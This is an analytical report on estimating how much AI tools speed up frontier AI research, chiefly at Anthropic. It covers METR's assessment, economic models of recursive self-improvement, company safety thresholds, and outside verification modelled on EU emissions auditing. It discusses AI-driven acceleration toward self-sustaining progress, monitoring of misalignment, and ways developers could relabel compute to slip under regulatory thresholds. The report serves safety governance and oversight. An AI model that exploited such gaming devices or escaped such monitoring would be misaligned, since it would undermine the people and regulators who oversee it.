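Even a perfect trial would only show how much more staff get done with AI tools. To estimate how much that speeds up model progress, a developer also has to know how much research depends on labour as opposed to compute, and how much model progress depends on research. A developer can instead measure how fast the models are improving and then estimate how much of any speedup came from AI tools. METR has used both approaches on Anthropic. Kwa's note of July 2026 uses the first, starting from the amount of code, and the November assessment uses the second, starting from the performance of the models.

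### From eight times the code to an uplift of 2.83

Kwa turned the eightfold rise in code into an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83, with the standard model, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, assuming that coding was half of the job before AI. Cobb-Douglas builds in a middling view of how easily code can replace other work. A more general model, CES (constant elasticity of substitution), makes this adjustable through a number called σ. At σ = 0, code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions. At σ = 1 the model becomes Cobb-Douglas, and at higher values plenty of one increasingly makes up for a lack of the other. If *g* is how many times faster AI makes coding, β is the share of time that went on coding before AI, *M* is the rise in code and *U* is the uplift, then:

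U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

A developer that knows *M* can solve these for *U* at any value of σ. With eight times the code, the answer barely moves, because researchers would also change how they spend their time. Kwa's approximation shows how closely the effects cancel:

change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The part in square brackets is zero when *M* is e², or about 7.4, and only 0.08 when *M* is 8. The precision of the result is therefore a lucky accident. Anthropic's stock-market filing later gave a multiple of 45 for the third quarter. If that figure had the same definition as the eightfold one, the method would say very little:

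| Substitution between code and other work | Uplift with 8 times the code | Uplift with 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| Low (σ = 0.5) | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| High (σ = 2) | 2.91 | 12.2 |

The extreme case is a strict bottleneck, where σ = 0 and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. If coding took no time at all, researchers could spend the coding half of their day on that other work, doubling the time it gets. Uplift could therefore never exceed 2, and the amount of useful code could at most double. Kwa concludes that an eightfold rise in code rules this case out.

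That follows only if researchers write no more code than their research needs. Someone who believes that planning and judgement are a strict bottleneck could accept the same figure and conclude that at least three quarters of the code is surplus.

### Doubts about the extra code

The calculation treats a new line of code as equal in value to an old one. Kwa thinks AI probably speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code. He models this by assuming that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on routine code, so a 9.4-fold speedup on routine code means a 2.1-fold speedup on high-stakes code. If routine code took up between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Also correcting for the greater length of AI code lowers it to between 1.8 and 2.1.

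Code that people would never have written by hand is harder to value, but Kwa suggests a minimum. Suppose someone spends an hour producing a dashboard that would have taken 25 hours by hand. If that was a sensible use of the hour, the dashboard is worth at least an hour of ordinary coding, so each of the 25 hours is worth at least 4% of an ordinary one. But people don't always use their time sensibly. Kwa notes that writing code is often more fun than it used to be, so people may spend more time on it than their research needs. Company policy can also affect how they divide their time.

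Together, these doubts can lower the estimate a lot. If the new code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it is worthless, useful code has risen 2.7-fold and the uplift is only 1.6. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than code. If AI also makes the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

### Adding compute

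The next step is to allow for compute. Written out in full, the formula behind Redwood's estimates, which Kwa borrows, is:

research output = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 raises research output by a factor of 1.77. With Redwood's allowance for larger training runs, progress is then about 1.5 times as fast as normal. This may explain why Anthropic said in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling its pace of progress, even though its researchers were probably more than twice as productive by then or soon after.

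The uncertainties multiply at each step. The table follows the same eightfold rise in code through these steps under fairly cautious, middle and fairly generous assumptions.

| Step | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in code, after any correction for length | 4.4 | 8 | 8 |
| Share of the job that was coding | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| **Uplift** | **1.6** | **2.8** | **4.3** |
| Exponent on labour | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
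| **Research output** | **1.1** | **1.8** | **2.8** |
| **Pace of progress** | **1.1** | **1.5** | **2.2** |

The same code figure is therefore consistent with both almost no acceleration and more than a doubling. Even if Anthropic published how its researchers spend their time, we would still have to guess the exponent on labour.

### Can labour make up for a shortage of compute?

The formula for research output is a Cobb-Douglas model, so it makes the disputed assumption that enough labour can always make up for a lack of compute. Extra labour can save some compute, for instance by catching bugs before a run starts or stopping a hopeless run early. But some ideas can only be shown to work in large experiments, which extra thinking can't replace.

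The disagreement matters little at today's uplifts and enormously at much larger ones. The next table holds compute fixed and keeps labour's weight at 0.55:

| How labour and compute combine | Research output with 4 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to substitute (σ = 0.5) | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 2.1 | 12.6 |
| Easy to substitute (σ = 2) | 2.4 | 35 |

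Someone who expects compute to hold research back and someone who expects an explosion should therefore predict roughly the same thing for a company with an uplift of four. Evidence that Anthropic has sped up can't settle which of them is right about what happens when AI supplies far more labour.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to measure substitution between labour and compute. Parker Whitfill, a co-author, and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to measure it from changes in the relative prices of the two, but the results were inconclusive. The best test would give teams random amounts of labour and compute, which is expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people would be cheaper.

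The easiest suggestion to carry out is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. This probably wouldn't work, because doubling the researchers raises output by a factor of 1.38, 1.46 or 1.51 under the three assumptions in the table, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. Asking managers about a tenfold increase in researchers would be better, since the answers should then be about 2, 3.5 or 4.8.

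### When acceleration would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues mainly want to know whether progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. In their framework, better models add to research effort, more effort improves the algorithms, and better algorithms lead to better models. They describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input grows by 1%, and multiply the links together:

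return to research × effect of capabilities on research effort × effect of algorithms on capabilities

If the product is above 1, progress speeds up by itself. If it is below 1, progress slows down unless staff or compute keep growing.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. The paper takes efficiency and inputs to have both tripled each year, which gives a return of about 1. Developers therefore had to triple their inputs every year to keep improving their algorithms at a steady rate. This means uplift has to keep rising for progress to stay faster. If uplift rises to three and then stays there, progress speeds up for a while and then drifts back towards its old rate.

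Cunningham and colleagues estimate the link from algorithms to capabilities at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. For the product to reach 1, each additional index point would have to raise research effort by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

They compare this with a rough estimate of what has happened so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. If AI gave researchers no uplift then and a fourfold uplift more recently, each point was worth:

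4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

That is 9% per point, so by this estimate the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining. The authors think the percentage has been rising and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

The comparison could be wrong in either direction. Staff reported the fourfold uplift for Mythos Preview, but the score comes from a different model. The uplift also measures people's productivity, and if research effort rises only with labour to the power of 0.55, the 9% falls to 5%. The threshold, however, could be too high. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress of up to tenfold a year. At that rate, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%, so the 9% would exceed it.

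### The missing data

Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that would help most:

- the compute used to train models released since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving
- the division of research spending between staff, data, experiments and internal inference
- direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced

They found no data on internal inference spending. The closest thing is OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, the share six months earlier must have been 1% or less.

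Spending on inference offers another way to estimate the effect of capabilities on research effort. If a company always buys the cheapest mix of inputs, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. The effect of an extra index point is then γ times inference's share of research spending, where γ measures how much a better model is worth compared with running more copies of the current one. The paper puts γ between 0.15 and 0.3.

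The developer from the earlier examples rents 54 million accelerator-hours at $2.50 each and pays its staff $200 million, for a total of $335 million. It spends about $6 million of that, or 2%, on its agents. By this method, an extra index point adds at most 0.3 × 2%, or 0.6%, to its research effort. The developer would have to spend at least half its total on inference to reach 15%.

The survey gave 9% per point for Anthropic, about 15 times as much. The companies are different, and one of them is fictional, but the gap is too wide to ignore. Staff may well overestimate their uplift. The formula, one of the few that turn an input share into an effect on progress, also works only if the company's spending is already close to the cheapest mix of inputs. It is doubtful that any company's is when the agents improve every few months, because budgets and habits take time to catch up.

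### Credits that add up to more than 100%

Attributing past progress to its causes runs into the same double counting as crediting a researcher and an agent for their joint results. Suppose AI tools give a company the equivalent of four times the labour while it also triples its compute. By the formula above, research output rises to 3.5 times its old level. The obvious way to credit each input is to ask how much of the gain the company would have lost without it:

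| | Research output | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| With both increases | 3.5 | – |
| Without the extra labour | 1.6 | 75% |
| Without the extra compute | 2.1 | 55% |

The shares add up to about 130% because extra labour is more useful when there is extra compute for it to direct, and this method counts that joint benefit in both shares. The total can be even higher when both inputs are essential. A company with no labour or no compute would produce nothing, so this method could credit each with 100% of the output.

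Logarithms avoid the double counting because they turn multiplication into addition. They give labour 61% of the credit and compute 39%. Spending shares also add up to 100%, because they describe the effect of small changes, for which the joint benefit is negligible. Neither method is more correct than asking what the company would have lost. A company that wants to know what would happen if it stopped using AI tools needs the 75% figure, even though it doesn't fit into a breakdown that adds up to 100%.

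### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment avoids most of this chain by starting from how fast the models improved. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They interviewed staff and saw company data on pre-training, reinforcement learning and training compute, as well as test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

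*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, explains that a marked acceleration in progress would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute.

Anthropic's main published measure is AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as finding as much progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

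Some of the strongest evidence comes from models the public has not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three internal models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gives an estimate of 1.7, which excludes the newest models. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate for Opus 5.5, published in late September, was at least 1.5.

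METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and selections of models. 80,000 Hours' podcast transcript *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) reports that almost every version gave a result of around 2. The result therefore doesn't depend on one technical choice, but all the versions could still share a problem, and critics have suggested several.

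The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 12 index points a year and then gained 23. If six of the 23 came from one big run, the underlying rate is 17 points a year, so the rate rose by a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.9. Ord's own estimate, after allowing for the jump, is also about 1.4. METR, however, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris says the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but Anthropic blacked out most of the other evidence, so outsiders can't weigh it against Ord's argument.

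The acceleration also looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with other companies' models instead of Anthropic's earlier ones. Some of Anthropic's progress may have come from catching up to a level that others had already reached. METR's alternative explanation is that Anthropic tuned its models less closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

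The choice of baseline could matter even more. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. On three of four measures, these models improved two to three times as fast as models without this ability, while the fourth showed no acceleration. A baseline period may therefore contain both a slow stretch and a fast one. If a company gained 6 points a year in the first half of the period, 12 in the second half and 18 since then, its current pace is twice the average for the whole period but only 1.5 times the pace of the second half. METR itself says Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

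Finally, the index covers tasks that are easy to grade. Cunningham and colleagues show that the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms could accelerate without the broad ones that matter for the rest of the economy. Naam argues that something like this is already happening. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that agents at OpenAI could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the trend on METR's benchmark implied. This evidence comes from a different company, but it is a good reason not to read the 1.9 as a doubling in usefulness. The index may also miss real gains. METR points out that improvement on mathematics tests has hardly sped up, although AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

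METR's overall judgement, which Infobae reports as a range of 1.3 to 3, is more believable than the statistical interval, because the interval doesn't account for most of the objections above.

### What it means for AI to cause 80%

METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) says more cautiously that 80% could be due to AI.

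METR reached the 80% figure partly by ruling out other explanations. A burst of hiring, a store of new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but in METR's view they can't explain why it has lasted. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute, though compute for experiments may still have grown faster. The timing supports METR's explanation, since the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. But METR believes other causes were probably important in late 2025, which weakens this evidence. The 80% figure applies to October 2026, not the whole year.

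The percentage has at least two possible meanings. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, it could be a share of the 0.9 increase in pace, or a share of the logarithm of 1.9, which suits causes that multiply together.

| | By subtraction | In logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Pace without AI | 1 + (0.2 × 0.9) = 1.18 | 1.9^0.2 = 1.14 |
| Factor by which AI speeds up progress | 1.9 ÷ 1.18 = 1.61 | 1.9^0.8 = 1.67 |

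The difference between the two versions is small compared with the uncertainty in the 1.9. In both, Anthropic would have been moving 14–18% faster than before even without AI, and AI multiplied its pace by about 1.6 or 1.7, not 1.9.

Without the other causes, Anthropic could lose more than the remaining 20% of the gain. If AI multiplies the pace by 1.61 and everything else multiplies it by 1.18, the combined pace is 1.9. Removing everything else would leave a pace of 1.61, a loss of 0.29 out of the 0.9 gain, or 32%. Together with the 80% credited to AI, the shares add up to 112%.

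The 1.6 figure can also be used to check estimates of uplift. By Redwood's formula, progress at 1.6 to 1.7 times the normal pace corresponds to staff working 3.2 to 3.7 times as fast. This is a little above Kwa's estimate for the second quarter and far below the twelvefold gain that some staff reported in October. Because the formula's exponent is very uncertain, this is only mild evidence that Kwa's estimate and the chain from code to progress are roughly right, and that the October polls were much too high.

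### Company thresholds

These estimates matter in practice because companies have tied safety measures to them. Anthropic's threshold is reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

In August, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read its report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold.

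Whether the threshold has been reached depends on whether it counts all acceleration or only the part caused by AI. Anthropic's April statement referred to a sustained doubling "attributable" to AI. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, a total pace of 1.97 is not enough, because AI's own factor is still below 2. The total would have to reach about 2.4 if the 80% applies to logarithms, or 2.7 by simple subtraction. A company that compared its total pace with the threshold would raise a warning earlier, and would not first have to work out how much of the acceleration AI caused. That is the better rule for safety, since a faster pace leaves less time for testing, whatever its cause.

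On 5 November, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks". According to his statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, the analysis will cover where Anthropic stands against its policy and what it is doing to strengthen safety and security. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic has already said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current speed and what it expects from its next models. The company added only that it is evaluating the implications.

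Other companies have set different thresholds. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of a substantial acceleration. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework placed a model at its "High" level if it was as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One criterion for its "Critical" level was producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row.

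A threshold based on staff can be reached much earlier than one based on pace. An extra engineer for every researcher at most doubles the labour, which by Redwood's formula raises the pace to about 1.3 times what it was. But the staff threshold is no easier to measure. The agents in the earlier example did the work of 0.75 people for every member of staff, but the plausible range of conversion factors means the figure could be from 0.5 to 1.2, so the developer couldn't say whether its agents amounted to one assistant per member of staff.

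Thresholds also need to apply well before AI can do research alone. METR said in May that Anthropic's February risk report had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR found roughly that situation at Anthropic, where progress had sped up mainly because people were using AI as an assistant.

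## Reporting the figures and checking them from outside

Safety thresholds are of little use unless someone outside the company can check the figures behind them. Toner and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence on automated AI research currently comes from patchy, voluntary company releases. A company can choose which month to describe, which unit to use and whether to mention a change of definition. A short statement that covers the same items every time would remove much of that freedom.

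### A one-page disclosure

The fictional developer could report its figures for the six months in two tables. The first covers the boundary, changes of method and gaps. A few entries, such as those on suppliers and the previous period, are new details invented for the example.

| Part of the statement | Entry |
|---|---|
| People | 400 research and engineering staff, including safety researchers |
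| Compute | All working accelerator-hours used for research, including failed and abandoned runs |
| Left out | The service for customers, idle chips, and the compute that trained the AI tools |
| Data suppliers | One made a fifth of its data with models. The other refused to answer, so its entry is "unknown" |
| Change of method | Grading models now count as AI tools. This raises the previous period's compute share from 6% to 9% |
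| Withheld from the public | Total accelerator-hours, number of chips, size of the final training run, and the agents' cost at rental prices. The regulator and the outside reviewer have all four |

The second table gives the AI tools' share under each rule.

| Quantity | What counts as AI | AI share | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Running agents | 5% | Up to 6%, because 1% of working hours had no label |
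| Compute | Agents, synthetic data and graders | 13% | Up to 14%, for the same reason |
| Compute | The above, plus every experiment that agents launched | 34% | 26% if agents get credit only for the compute they caused |
| Running time | Agent-workdays | 75% | 71% if staff really work ten-hour days |
| Labour | Human-equivalent work by agents | 43% | 32–55% |
| Cost of staff and agents | Agents, at list prices | 17% | Much lower at rental prices |
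| Merged code | Lines labelled as AI | 85% | 76% after correcting for length |
| Acceleration | – | No figure | No baseline without AI tools |

All the shares except labour and code are input shares. The code figure is part of the work share. A developer that grades its tasks would add the result here, along with its graders' error rate. It is better to leave acceleration blank than to guess it from the other rows.

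If the earlier figure were not restated using the new method, the developer's use of AI tools would seem to have more than doubled, from 6% to 13% of compute. With the restated figure, the rise is from 9% to 13%.

The developer also needs to consider whether rivals could work out the withheld figures from the published ones. Suppose it also disclosed that agents made up 3% of the combined bill at rental prices. A rival that guessed the wage bill at $200 million would conclude that the agents cost about $6.2 million, or 2.5 million hours at $2.50 each. If those hours are 5% of the compute, the total is about 50 million. Even allowing for rounding, since 3% could mean anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, the rival would know that the total was between about 41 and 58 million hours. The developer can publish the 17% at list prices more safely, because it is harder to work out from list prices how many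 chips it took to run the agents.

### How the EU checks emissions figures

A statement like this is reliable only if it is checked well. In the European Union's Emissions Trading System, which has run since 2005, the operator of every large power station and factory has a motive to under-report emissions, because each year it must hand over one allowance for every tonne emitted. If allowances cost €70, an operator that hides 10,000 tonnes saves €700,000.

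Before the year starts, the operator writes a monitoring plan that lists its sources of emissions, its meters and its calculations, and a public authority has to approve it. The operator also needs approval for significant changes to the plan, so it can't wait for the results and then pick the method that gives the lowest figure.

The EU's Monitoring and Reporting Regulation grades data quality in tiers. For many fuels, the uncertainty in the amount burned can be up to 7.5% at the lowest tier and 1.5% at the highest. Larger plants generally have to use the highest tier unless they can show doing so is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive.

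After the year ends, an independent verifier examines the operator's emissions report. The operator chooses and pays the verifier, which is a weakness, but a national body accredits and supervises verifiers and can suspend them. The verifier traces figures back to meter readings and invoices, usually visits the site, and asks the operator to correct any errors.

A materiality limit sets how much error a verifier can accept. The limit is 5% of reported emissions for most plants and 2% for those emitting more than 500,000 tonnes a year. For a plant under the 5% limit that reports 100,000 tonnes, an error of more than 5,000 tonnes is material on size alone. A smaller error is also material if it could change how the authority treats the report.

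Finally, the outside verifier gives an opinion stating its assurance, or degree of confidence, that the reported figure is right. Auditors distinguish two levels. For limited assurance, the verifier mainly asks questions and looks for implausible numbers, then states that it saw nothing to suggest a material error. For reasonable assurance, it tests the underlying records and states that the figure is free of material error. Emissions trading requires reasonable assurance, which is high but never absolute.

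### Which checks would work for AI

Total compute would be the easiest figure to verify because several organisations hold records of it. The fictional developer rents 54 million accelerator-hours at $2.50 each, so its bills should come to $135 million. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws an average of 1.4 kilowatts, the data centres should have used about 76 million kilowatt-hours. If the developer left 6 million accelerator-hours out of its report, the bills would be $15 million higher than the reported compute implies, and electricity use would be 8.4 million kilowatt-hours higher. To conceal this, the developer would need false records from its cloud provider as well as its own. The electricity check is less precise because power use varies with the work and data centres often have several customers.

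These records, such as electricity meter readings, don't show whether the chips were running an agent or a person's experiment, so the verifier also has to draw hours at random from the job logs and check the label of the job behind each one. If about 1% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of around 900 hours would be enough to estimate the error to within 0.65 percentage points, which is 5% of the 13% share. This would take a few people some weeks and require access to confidential code.

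The materiality limit should apply to the AI tools' hours, because the published share depends on them. Half a million of the developer's working hours had no label. That is 1% of its total compute, well inside a 5% limit, but 7.7% of the 6.5 million hours that AI tools used. If the limit applied to the AI tools' hours, the developer would have to trace the unlabelled jobs before it could get a clean opinion on the 13%.

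Labour figures are harder to check. The verifier can compare running time with the logs, but the 43% figure depends on people's estimates of how long the work would have taken them. Even the low end of its 32–55% range would exceed any limit close to 5%. The verifier could still confirm that the developer drew its sample at random, and have other engineers repeat some of the estimates.

Task grades are also hard to check from outside. If a developer and its reviewer disagree about whether an agent led a task or only collaborated, they have no measurement to settle it, whereas a plant and its verifier who disagree about the carbon in a batch of coal can send a sample to an accredited laboratory. It is useful for the reviewer to measure how often independent graders agree, but the graders could all be too generous.

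Baselines are even harder to check, and emissions trading offers no method for checking them because operators pay only for what they emitted. A reviewer can test alternative explanations for an apparent acceleration and give a range, as METR did at Anthropic, but this is a research judgement rather than an audit.

| Figure | What a reviewer can check it against | Realistic result |
|---|---|---|
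| Total compute | Job logs, bills and electricity | Reasonable assurance |
| AI tools' share of compute | Job logs and a random sample of jobs | Reasonable assurance, if the labels are good |
| Agents' running time | System logs and token counts | Reasonable assurance |
| Human-equivalent work | Repeated estimates by other engineers | Limited assurance |
| Task grades | Independent graders | Limited assurance at best |
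| Acceleration | Test scores and rival explanations | An expert opinion with a wide range |

The monitoring plan is probably the part most worth copying. A developer that had to agree its definitions with a regulator before each period began could still choose flattering ones, but it couldn't change them after seeing the results. Data tiers would also be useful. For instance, a regulator could accept a team's estimate of its agent use from a small company but require complete job logs from a large one.

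### A survey that could hardly report danger

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the closest thing in AI to a verifier's report. They show what an outsider can find, but they are not formal assurance, because no accreditation body supervises METR and no regulation sets a materiality limit.

Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. Most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was that this was unlikely, with a chance below 50%, so the survey could not distinguish someone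 who thought the chance was 1% from someone who thought it was 45%.

Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they either had been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and expected the company to correct this.

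Checking only the worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose four of 16 people believe that a model meets the threshold, but two of them tick "no" by mistake and two of the others tick "yes" by mistake. The survey still shows four. If the company follows up only those four, it corrects the two mistaken "yes" answers and the count falls to two, half the true number. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, although it received only summaries of them.

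The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, one of Anthropic's stricter safety levels, and staff read in the first sentence that their answers were a main input to deciding whether that level applied. The key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an option for chances below 1%. It also suggested tracking both algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs, which would come closer to measuring what AI tools contribute.

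METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence from outside the report. The public had been using Opus 4.6 for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a dangerous field of research. A reviewer can't rely on this kind of evidence for a model that only the developer's staff have used.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2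 overall". METR's figure of 1.97 came from one leading indicator in the private data.

The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it misled readers about how close the company was to its threshold. A reader could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

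The gap between 1.97 and 2 is only 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. It could still be material under emissions trading rules, because the company's obligations depend on which side of the threshold the figure falls. When an estimate is near a threshold, the developer should publish the estimate and its range, not just which side it falls on.

### What redaction cost readers

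METR's later assessment of acceleration at Anthropic had a bigger problem, because METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk but not most of its best evidence. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data and redact anything that was not public. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers could at least see where the gaps were.

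Mowshowitz notes that the redactions covered the analysis of what might slow progress down. Readers learned that METR had found no clear bottleneck, but they couldn't judge how thoroughly it had looked for one or whether the data supported a different reading. This matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Redaction can also make a company look better than it is. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Examples missing from the public version led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but did neither.

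Redactions don't always weaken a report so much. METR (2025) compared the full and public drafts of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage and found the redactions justified on balance. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, hardly any of the redacted information was important to the conclusions, and the report identifies the exceptions. A reviewer who has seen both versions can tell readers whether the missing parts would change the answer, which is far more useful than an unexplained redaction.

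Anthropic has given two reasons for its redactions. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive. He also argued that publishing them could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said the company was still weighing the trade-off.

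The second reason is serious, because if a particular way of using agents had doubled the pace of research, publishing it could help every competitor do the same. But both reasons would justify the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which one decided a given case. The second reason is also a much weaker argument for withholding totals than for withholding techniques. A rival learns little about how to speed up its research from the number 1.97, which Anthropic let METR publish in November but which could have been published in August.

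Regulators could see the full evidence even if competitors can't. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Routinely requiring companies to file this evidence in confidence would be less dramatic, and would also cover companies that had never invited an outside reviewer.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

A company that sells coding agents benefits from saying that its own engineers rely on them. Investors may also pay more for a company whose research is speeding up, and Anthropic was preparing what NDTV said could be the largest share offering in history while METR was working. The risk of lawsuits and penalties for false statements to investors discourages companies from inventing figures, but not from choosing units that make their figures look better.

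Companies have equally strong reasons to understate the figures. A company that crosses its own threshold has to pay for better security and may have to slow down, and a high figure could lead regulators to intervene. Staff who want the next model released on time also have a reason to understate.

A company can act on both motives at once. It can tell customers that AI writes 90% of its code and tell safety officials that progress is less than twice as fast, and both statements may be true because they measure different things. Anthropic has published figures of both kinds, although that doesn't show it chose them for this reason. Always disclosing every row makes such selection harder.

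Suppose a regulator ordered a special review of any developer whose AI tools used more than 12% of its research compute. The fictional developer, at 13%, could get its figure down to 12% or less without changing how it does research. The table assumes its synthetic data and its graders used 2 million hours each.

| Device | Calculation (millions of hours) | Reported share | How a reviewer could notice |
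|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 ÷ 50 | 13% | – |
| Relabel graders as part of training | 4.5 ÷ 50 | 9% | The job logs show which model was running |
| Have an affiliate make the synthetic data | 4.5 ÷ 48 | 9.4% | The developer receives data from a company with the same owner |
| Count idle chips in the total | 6.5 ÷ 54 | 12% | The definition differs from the one in the monitoring plan |

Work moved to an affiliate is probably the hardest to catch, because the reviewer may not have access to the affiliate's logs. Emissions accountants would look at who controls the affiliate, and people accounting for AI's contribution should do the same. A developer that wanted to look more automated could use the same methods in reverse, or leave agents running overnight.

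Some changes of definition are disclosed openly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on its updated threshold for automated AI research, alongside other changes to its policy. Disclosing the change is good practice, but readers comparing February with August need the results under both the old and new thresholds, just as companies restate their base-year emissions.

### Where OpenAI's restricted compute went

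A change in the figures can be misleading even when it reflects a real change in the work. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, chips assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in a week, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which OpenAI says offset about 85% of the decline.

These percentages are enough to work out roughly how large each part was. If Astra-class work used *A* chips before the restriction and other models used *B*, then:

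0.172*B* = 0.85 × 0.592*A*, so *B* ≈ 2.9*A*

Astra's share of the chips therefore fell from about a quarter to about 11%, while the company's total fell by only 2%. A regulator who looked only at Astra would have seen its compute drop by more than half, even though the company as a whole had almost as much as before.

OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with substitution, and staff also described finding other uses for the chips. But the month was unusual. Most of the Astra compute between 20 July and 6 August was used to test new safety and security measures, so some of it might have become free anyway. The data also cover only reinforcement learning and don't show whether work on other models was as useful as the Astra work it replaced.

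OpenAI was following its own safety rules and published the result itself, so this was not gaming. But a company trying to get around a limit would produce much the same figures. Any rule that restricts one model, team or type of job therefore needs an account of total compute across the developer and its affiliates, so that a regulator can tell whether the work stopped or moved.

### What the law requires

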